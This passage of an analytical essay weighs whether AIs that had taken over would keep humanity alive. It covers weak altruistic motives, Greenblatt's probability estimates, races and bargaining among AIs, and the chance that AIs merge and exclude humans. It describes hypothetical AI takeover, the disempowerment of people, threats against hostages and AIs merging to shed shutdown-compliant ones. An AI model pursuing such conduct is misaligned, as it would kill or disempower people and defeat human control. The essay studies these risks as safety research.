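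A commenter under Soares's 2023 post describes such an objection as respect for the boundaries of other beings. It would give an AI a reason not to trample on existing humans, though not a reason to create humans if none existed. The commenter expects this attitude to form by default in AIs whose messy values come partly from human culture.

An AI could also act as if it had a fixed-fraction motive because extra resources were becoming less useful to it. Suppose its goal is logarithmic, so that every doubling of its resources is worth the same. If it gives up a share *c*, it loses

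−ln(1 − *c*) ≈ *c*

on that scale, however much it started with. If human survival has a fixed value *H* on the same scale, the AI spares humanity when *H* is greater than *c*, which is exactly the fixed-fraction rule. The number of stars matters only if every star is worth as much to the AI as the one before. Greenblatt says he isn't assuming diminishing returns, but they would be enough to give him the behaviour he predicts.

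Christiano also suggests thinking of a mind as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind. If the agents divide the universe in proportion to their weight, then kind agents with a trillionth of the weight get at least a billion stars. If the AI instead adds up all its preferences and looks for the highest total, those agents may get nothing, because every star would add slightly more to the total if it were used for something else. Nobody knows which of these descriptions would fit a superintelligence.

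Another commenter accepts that an AI might set aside shares, but worries that it would care just as much about countless other things. This objection works only if there are enough other things. If a billion causes have equal shares, humanity's billionth would still cover a month's delay nearly 60 times over. With a trillion causes, its share would cover less than two days of delay.

The same commenter thinks that people who stress how few resources humanity needs are confusing two claims. Because humanity needs so little, a fixed-fraction motive can be extremely weak and still be enough. But that doesn't make an AI's motive any more likely to take that form, and the commenter sees no argument for putting the probability that it does above 50%.

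### How other aims could distort a weak motive

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Even if an AI did spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", they expect this would go badly, because the AI's other preferences would change how it acted on this one.

They compare an AI's desire to preserve humanity with people's desire to preserve nature. Many people want to preserve nature, but few want to preserve every part of it. Given enough power, these people would probably get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and at least anaesthetise animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to improve people first, according to its own tastes.

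The motive to spare humanity can also take many forms. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every human wish within a fixed budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. Another AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third might decide that all living things are people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and doubt that an AI would develop such a motive at all.

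In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares denies that even people have the simple kindness Christiano describes. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but his other values would affect how he did it. If the same $5 could satisfy those preferences in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He concedes that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to respect what existing people want, in precisely the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

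Christiano thinks the phrase "precisely the right way" greatly overstates how exact an AI's kindness would have to be. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. They could ask the creatures what they wanted and respect their independence, without a complete theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection. Christiano asks only whether the creatures would consider the help as bad as death, and he thinks ordinary kindness is usually enough to avoid that.

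A third participant argued more simply that if you are afraid of ruining aliens' lives by helping them, you can leave them alone. This is a strong reply where doing nothing is safe, but an AI can't spare humanity just by leaving people alone. Its industry would heat the planet and its solar collectors would block the sunlight, so it would have to work out what people need and change its plans to provide it.

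Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where these exchanges took place, doubts that a superintelligence's kindness would survive reflection. An AI might start out caring about existing people and then conclude that it had no reason to prefer them to all the people who could exist. It might decide that its kindness should go to some ideal human-like being, and replace actual humans with that. Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness would avoid reflection that led to a result it found horrifying. Habryka replied that the AI might not find the result horrifying, even if he would.

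He compares this with how people's concern for gods has changed. People who stop believing in gods don't feel that they have betrayed their values, because they think the old idea was a mistake. But gods turned out not to exist, which weakens the comparison. If an AI changed its mind about what a person is, 8 billion people would still be telling it that they wanted to live.

The discussion led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand.

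The distortion objection is a much stronger argument against a good future than against survival. An AI could misunderstand human wishes in many ways and still leave people alive, as it does in several of the supplement's examples. But some distortions would kill people, and others might leave them alive in conditions they would consider worse than death. A weak motive also gives the AI little reason to get the details right, except where doing so takes almost no effort.

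### Weak motives that point towards harm

If small preferences decide what happens to humanity, harmful ones matter as much as kind ones. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a tiny concern for weak beings, a trillionth of its motivation, couldn't also have an equally tiny enjoyment of its enemies' suffering or of exercising arbitrary power. The commenter said they might prefer a quick death to the result, and later criticised Christiano and Shulman for saying too little about outcomes worse than death.

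Christiano excluded such preferences from his argument at the start, and he agrees that an AI might well have them. He objects only to the claim that an AI would kill people because it was indifferent to them. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect the AI to do terrible things.

A preference can be harmful without malice. The commenter who wrote about peaches lists ways to improve Earth that would kill everyone on it, such as making it as beautiful as possible, filling it with some other intelligent life, or maximising how many of its inhabitants obey the law. An AI might have developed a slight preference for any of these in training. Greenblatt replies that an AI could do something else with Earth and still keep its people alive elsewhere using very little of its resources.

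This is a good answer if the AI wants to use the planet for something else. It fails if the AI wants to remake the people themselves, because it can't do that and also leave them as they are. If one weak preference favours leaving people as they are and another favours remaking them, the stronger will probably win, and how little the AI would give up by sparing humanity doesn't affect which is stronger.

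Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm humans, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than a fixation on the humans now alive. But the same argument counts against a wish to keep those humans alive, which is just as specific. A more general motive would avoid this problem, such as respect for what any existing intelligent being wants, which would protect aliens too. Several commenters doubt that an AI would acquire such a principle. Greenblatt answers that people give it some weight, although nobody designed them to.

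One commenter tests that answer by imagining a planet of conscious beings who want to build a superintelligence that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would strongly object to anyone stopping them. The commenter predicts that a significant part of humanity would demand that someone stop them by force, and concludes that human respect for others' preferences would be dangerous to weaker beings. This seems the wrong lesson, since people would intervene to keep the children alive. But the example does show that respect for what others want can give way to stronger values.

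### Motives that an AI never acts on

An AI could have a strong enough motive to spare humanity and still never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Making a plan, assigning it to someone and checking the result can take more effort than the goal seems to deserve. He thinks an AI might handle such priorities better, and considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

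The planning itself would take few resources, so a superintelligence wouldn't ignore humanity for lack of them. A million copies of an AI working on the problem for a year, at a kilowatt each, would use one gigawatt, about a 20,000th of humanity's present energy use. After industry had doubled six times, that would be less than a millionth of total energy use.

Timing is a more serious problem. People usually put off trivial priorities, often without harm, but if an AI put off protecting humans until it had plenty of spare resources, they might already be dead. For example, nine doublings of energy use would release enough waste heat to warm the planet by about 6 degrees. The AI would therefore have to act on one of its weakest motives early in its expansion, when delaying that expansion would also lose it the most.

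A long project may also give the AI repeated chances to change its mind. The commenter who wrote about peaches considers an AI that usually chooses what it likes best but occasionally chooses something else. Suppose its slight liking for a preserved Earth gives it a 1% chance of choosing to preserve it in a single, irreversible decision. If preserving Earth takes ten steps and the AI reconsiders at each step with the same odds, its chance of finishing is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

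The model is deliberately crude, and a real AI might commit to a plan after the first choice. But it gives a reason to be careful with evidence from conversations, because an AI that says, when asked, that it would save humanity might act differently over a project lasting years.

### Greenblatt's chain of probabilities

Greenblatt combines his judgements about weak motives into a rough estimate, on the assumption that AIs have already taken over. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, because they are racing one another, or because they never act on it. The chance that small motives exist and are enough is therefore

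0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%.

He also gives a 30% chance that AIs would have a large motive, meaning they would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. A motive that strong would usually overcome impatience or competition, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. This adjustment is about right, since removing 30% of the failures would leave 14%. The result rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.

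That leaves a 28% chance that the motives are missing or too weak. Greenblatt lowers this slightly to account for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and ends with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. This includes a 15% chance that everyone dies. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that split.

The multiplication is easy to check, but no measurement lies behind any of the numbers. Replies under the notes show how much the 85% can vary. Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons at about 35%, having put it above 50% in another reply. He gave about 75% to the chance that trade would provide the motive, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers it more for some other outcome. If those conditions hold and the two sources are independent, the chance of at least one is

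1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84

This nearly matches his original figure. But he agrees that whether an AI cares for its own reasons and whether trade would persuade it are correlated, since both depend partly on how natural it is for minds to be kind. If trade would also persuade every AI that cares for its own reasons, the chance is only 75%.

Others in the debate would give much lower figures for the chance that a suitable motive exists. Christiano could accept a chance as low as 50% that an AI cares at all, though not 10%, and he includes AIs that care in harmful ways. Soares has said he isn't sure he would put the chance that people end up dead despite whatever an AI cared about above 90%, which suggests a figure of roughly 10%. The table changes only the chance of a suitable motive and keeps Greenblatt's 20% chance of failure.

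| Basis for the first figure | Motive exists | Motive exists and is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's notes | 85% | 68% |
| His later figures, fully correlated | 75% | 60% |
| Christiano's lowest figure | 50% | 40% |
| Soares's rough confidence | 10% | 8% |

The peaches objection also affects this calculation. Greenblatt counts only motives that would lead an AI to give up a fixed share of its resources. If half of the AIs in his 85% instead had fixed-value motives too weak to justify the delay, the 85% would fall to 42.5% and the result to 34%. The commenter would rather raise the 20%, arguing that small motives fail by default, but the product would be the same.

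Greenblatt has revised his estimates in both directions. In 2023, under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to about 20%. After the discussion of his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. One reader wrote that they never know how seriously to take such percentages, and wondered whether people know enough to give a number at all. With numbers, readers can at least see which judgement a disagreement is about.

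The 20% is the combined chance that impatience, competition or failure to act defeats a small motive. If the three are independent and equally likely, each has only about a 7% chance of doing so. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Raising the chance for competition to 50% and leaving the other two at 7% would cut Greenblatt's 68% to 37%.

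## Several AIs in competition

An AI that rules alone and pauses its expansion for a month loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe. If two AIs are expanding side by side and only one pauses, the one that pauses can lose most of what it would otherwise have had. Almost none of this is wasted, because the rival takes it.

This difference is why Christiano puts conflict between AIs at the top of his list of dangers. In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that powerful AIs in conflict may need to develop fast, or grab resources from people, to win. Developing a couple of days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but it can give one of them a much larger share. He ranks an AI killing people for resources out of pure indifference last among the causes on his list.

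### A month's pause between equals

Suppose two AIs control equally large industries that double in a time *D*, and one AI stops growing for a time *T* to protect people. By the time it starts again, its rival is 2^(*T*/*D*) times as large. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same, and the AI that paused ends up with this share of everything the two acquire:

1 ÷ (1 + 2^(*T*/*D*))

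The middle column below gives that share for a one-month pause. The right-hand column gives the longest pause an AI would accept if it were willing to lose a thousandth of what it would otherwise get. A thousandth is the lower bound of what Greenblatt calls "large" motives.

| Doubling time | Final share after a month's pause | Longest pause for a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 1 day |
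| 1 month | 33% | 2 hours |
| 1 week | 5% | 29 minutes |
| 1 day | about a billionth | 4 minutes |

Even with yearly doubling, the AI that paused gives up 2.9% of what it would have had, more than a billion times what an AI ruling alone would lose. The loss is slightly larger with more rivals. If one of ten equal AIs pauses for a month while the others double every week, its share falls from 10% to 0.5%.

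If both AIs pause, each keeps its half and loses only the 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Two AIs that would each give up a millionth of their resources for humanity would therefore both prefer a joint pause to no pause. But each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says a race would override a weak motive to spare humanity only if the AIs cannot coordinate and any AI that tried to keep humans alive by itself would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. Whether the loss is substantial depends on speed. Some AIs might accept a 3% loss, but hardly any would accept the 90% loss in the weekly row.

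An AI with a comfortable lead can give up more. Binder points out that if the economy doubles every year, an AI with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. It would have 80% of their combined production, and pausing for a month would lower its share to 79%.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula assumes that the AI that paused never catches up, that growth has no limit, and that relative size alone decides what each AI gets. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines similar assumptions for countries, and none of them looks safe to rely on.

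Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader pulls further ahead and could eventually produce over 99% of world output. For the two AIs, this would make an early pause much more damaging than it looks. An AI that pauses for a month while both industries are doubling yearly then follows the same growth path as its rival, a month behind. If the rival is doubling every week by the time they divide up the Solar System, the AI that paused gets 5% of it, instead of the 49% it would get if both were still doubling yearly.

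Copying could help an AI that paused to catch up. Countries with less advanced technology, such as Japan and China in the last century, have often grown faster than the leader because they could adopt what others had developed. The AI could buy or steal its rival's designs, or take apart one of its robots. It would still have fewer factories than its rival, but they wouldn't have to be slower. Trade could help too, since each partner's growth then depends partly on what the other produces. But a rival with more than half of all output could refuse to trade and still come out ahead.

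Limits to growth would also let the slower AI catch up, unless the leader had already claimed the remaining resources. Forethought argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing the Solar System's resources. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get about 60% of those resources or over 90%.

Beyond the Solar System, a month's lead may matter less, because slightly faster ships can make it up. If galaxies go to whoever arrives first, an AI that launches identical ships a month late gets none of them, even if industry doubles only once a year. But a ship at 99.1% of the speed of light makes up a month on one at 99% within about 80 light years, and other large galaxies are millions of light years away, so the AI with the better ships would get there first. A month working on shelters wouldn't necessarily make an AI's ships worse.

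The formula could be far too optimistic if the AIs go to war. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. With monthly doubling, a month's pause leaves the rival twice as large. If they are right, the AI that paused might not keep its one-third share.

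### Holding back alone

One AI's restraint also does little to keep Earth intact. If one of two equal AIs stops growing, the other needs just one extra doubling to produce nearly all the waste heat that the two would have produced together. With weekly doubling, the first AI would have sacrificed most of its future to preserve the oceans for one more week. Greenblatt similarly argues that if even some AIs want to expand fast, fast expansion happens anyway, unless the AIs coordinate or the reluctant ones fight to stop it.

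Binder discussed why competition makes it hard to sustain a policy of slow growth in a July 2026 interview with Moorhouse for Forethought's podcast. His essay the following month describes the problem for human governments. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to permanently stop every other country from adopting a technology that would make it enormously rich, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." He also expects whoever controls the machines to reinvest most of what they produce to keep up with one another.

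The argument is strong against a promise to grow slowly forever. It is weaker against a single pause, or an agreement to move factories off Earth a few doublings early, because the AIs would be less tempted to cheat once most industry is in space. There would probably also be fewer AIs in control than there are governments now.

Lasting handicaps are much worse than pauses because they compound. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth at 0.79 a year with fossil fuels and at 0.45 to 0.50 without them. If one of two equal AIs gave up fossil fuels to protect the climate and the other didn't, the first would have only 14% to 18% of their combined industry after about five years, when the second had doubled six times. Even a tiny handicap adds up over enough doublings. Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. An AI that grew just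 1% more slowly than an equal rival over that stretch would finish with 42% of their combined industry.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a future in which many AIs keep competing and cooperating, and perhaps copy themselves until resources run short. In such a population, AIs that used any resources on humans would leave slightly fewer copies each generation. A weak motive to spare humans might therefore disappear over time, even if it survived the first race.

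An AI that cares about people and has rivals should probably save people in a way that doesn't depend on the rivals' restraint. Suppose it builds shelters after industry has doubled nine times, when growing everyone's food under lamps would take about 2% of all power. If the AI controls half of that power, this is 4% of its own, and its final share falls from 50% to about 49%. Running people as uploads would take far less power, once the AI had scanners. Either option still requires a stronger motive than a lone ruler would need, and somebody would have to defend the shelters. A rival might attack them if the people inside were useful to their protector, for instance as workers while robots were still scarce.

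### Agreements among AIs

Soares, replying to Christiano, says he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects they disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race ends early and the winner, with no rivals left, would lose very little by sparing humanity. This would help people only if they survived the race and the winner had some reason to spare them. Soares doubts the winner would have such a reason, so he doesn't offer short conflicts as a reason for hope. A short conflict might also be the most dangerous kind, because an AI that expects the next few days to settle everything has a strong reason to ignore side effects.

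The AIs might also avoid a race by merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggests that they could combine their utility functions, so that a single agent pursues a mixture of their goals. Two AIs could do this by jointly designing a successor, watching each other build it, and handing their resources over to it in stages.

Even a faint concern for people could survive a merger of AIs. Suppose 1,000 AIs merge with equal weight, and only one of them cares about humanity, enough to give up to a millionth of its resources. If the others are neutral and all of them value resources linearly, the merged AI would give up to a billionth, which is still more than enough for a month's pause. With only one such AI in the merger, the merged AI would be unwilling to pause for a month only if more than about 59,000 AIs merged.

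Without merging, an AI that cares could pay the others to wait. If it expects a share *s* of the total and would give up a fraction *w* of that share, it can compensate everyone for a month's joint pause when

*s* × *w* > 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

If an AI held 1% of the total resources and were willing to use a millionth of its share to spare humanity, that would be almost 600 times the amount needed. A billionth of its share would not quite be enough.

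These figures make an agreement look easy, and it may well be if the AIs can trust one another. AIs that had taken over together would already have cooperated on something difficult. But they would have had a common opponent, and allies often fall out after they win.

The AIs also have to be able to check that the others are keeping an agreement to pause. If industry doubles every week and an AI cheats for two days before the others notice, its share is 55% instead of 50%. If industry doubles every day, its share is 80%, and if industry doubles every year, it gains almost nothing. Satellites can detect the heat from large factories on Earth, but machinery on the far side of the Sun would be easier to hide. The payments create a similar problem. Most of the stars on offer would change hands long after the pause, so the AI that agreed to wait in exchange for them would have to trust the promise.

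The agreement must also come early enough. With weekly doubling, waste heat could endanger the oceans within weeks. AIs could presumably negotiate much faster than people, but building inspection systems or a joint successor takes physical work, and each AI would be tempted to keep growing until that work was finished.

AIs that want a deal may still fail to reach one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* calls an outcome a bargaining failure when it leaves each side much worse off than a negotiated agreement could have. It gives the example of a standoff like the Cold War, and warns that the worst cases could end in human extinction or something worse. Concern for humans might even make bargaining harder. A rival that knew an AI would make concessions to keep people alive could threaten to kill them unless the AI conceded more. The AI might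 then hide its concern, or refuse on principle to give in to threats, and people could die if the rival carried out the threat.

### Deals that leave people out

AIs could also reach an agreement that is excellent for them but does nothing for humanity. A commenter under Soares's post argues that several AIs could divide the universe, along with the gains from dismantling the biosphere, and forget to include humans in the negotiations. Another replies that AIs could trade with humans too, and that nobody has shown why AIs would find it easier to deal with one another. The second commenter suggests that people might have more to offer if they had AI tools or had enhanced their own intelligence. This reply is reasonable for the period before a takeover, but afterwards people would control almost nothing that the AIs couldn't take.

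The economist Robin Hanson has hoped that the laws robots use to keep the peace among themselves would indirectly protect people too. If the same laws protect human property, people could live comfortably on their savings, like retired people in a foreign country. Wei Dai answers that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws among themselves, let alone laws that also covered humans. He adds that an AI built to let people shut it down apparently couldn't merge with one that wasn't. The AIs most obedient to people might therefore be left out of the merger.

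Colonial history partly supports the pessimists. A third commenter under Soares's post expects competing AIs to join in disempowering humans, much as colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting one another, and eventually to settle their own differences peacefully. Even members of the same conquistador expedition fought among themselves. The comparison may understate the danger from AIs, since colonial powers often wanted the labour of the people they conquered, and AIs with enough robots would not need human labour.

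But a group of AIs would "forget" humanity only if none of them cared about it. A superintelligence that wanted people to live would say so, and by the figures above the others would lose very little by agreeing to spare them. Much therefore depends on whether at least one AI cares, and whether one is enough.

### Whether one caring AI is enough

More AIs do raise the chance that at least one has a motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%. If that applied separately to each of ten AIs, it would be almost certain that one or more of them cared. But the chance that all ten did would be only 20%. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if a single caring AI can protect everybody, and far more dangerous if a single indifferent one can ruin the planet. (AIs trained in similar ways on similar data would probably share their motives, which would bring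 both figures closer to 85%.)

Greenblatt notes that having many rogue AIs also makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, such as those from a pandemic.

People disagree about whether having several powerful AIs would protect humanity. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that humanity is likely to be safer with several than with one. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs would check and balance one another like the branches of the American government. *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, which discusses the book, contrasts this hope with Yudkowsky's view that people can't survive powerful AIs just by making sure there are many equal ones.

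Physical protection looks hard. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, points out that an AI guarding his home couldn't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To be safe, the guard would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house. The same applies to Earth, because an AI could own its whole surface and still lose the sunlight to collectors that somebody else had put around the Sun.

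An AI that wanted to spare humanity would have some options short of war. A shade against infrared sunlight would offset waste heat, whichever AI produced it. An AI with half of the world's industry might need a fifth of its power for four or five months to launch one. If its industry doubled yearly, that would set it back about as much as pausing growth for a month, but the shade would also counteract the rival's heat, which a pause would not. The rival could still destroy the shade, or produce more heat than it could offset within another few doublings.

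An indifferent rival would not want to destroy the shade for its own sake, so the caring AI would mainly need to make interference more trouble than it was worth. This is easier the more power it has. If caring AIs held over half of all industry, they could threaten to stop trading with any AI that wouldn't protect Earth, and then outgrow it. With 1%, they would have to pay their rivals, which would work only if those rivals were willing to keep a bargain.
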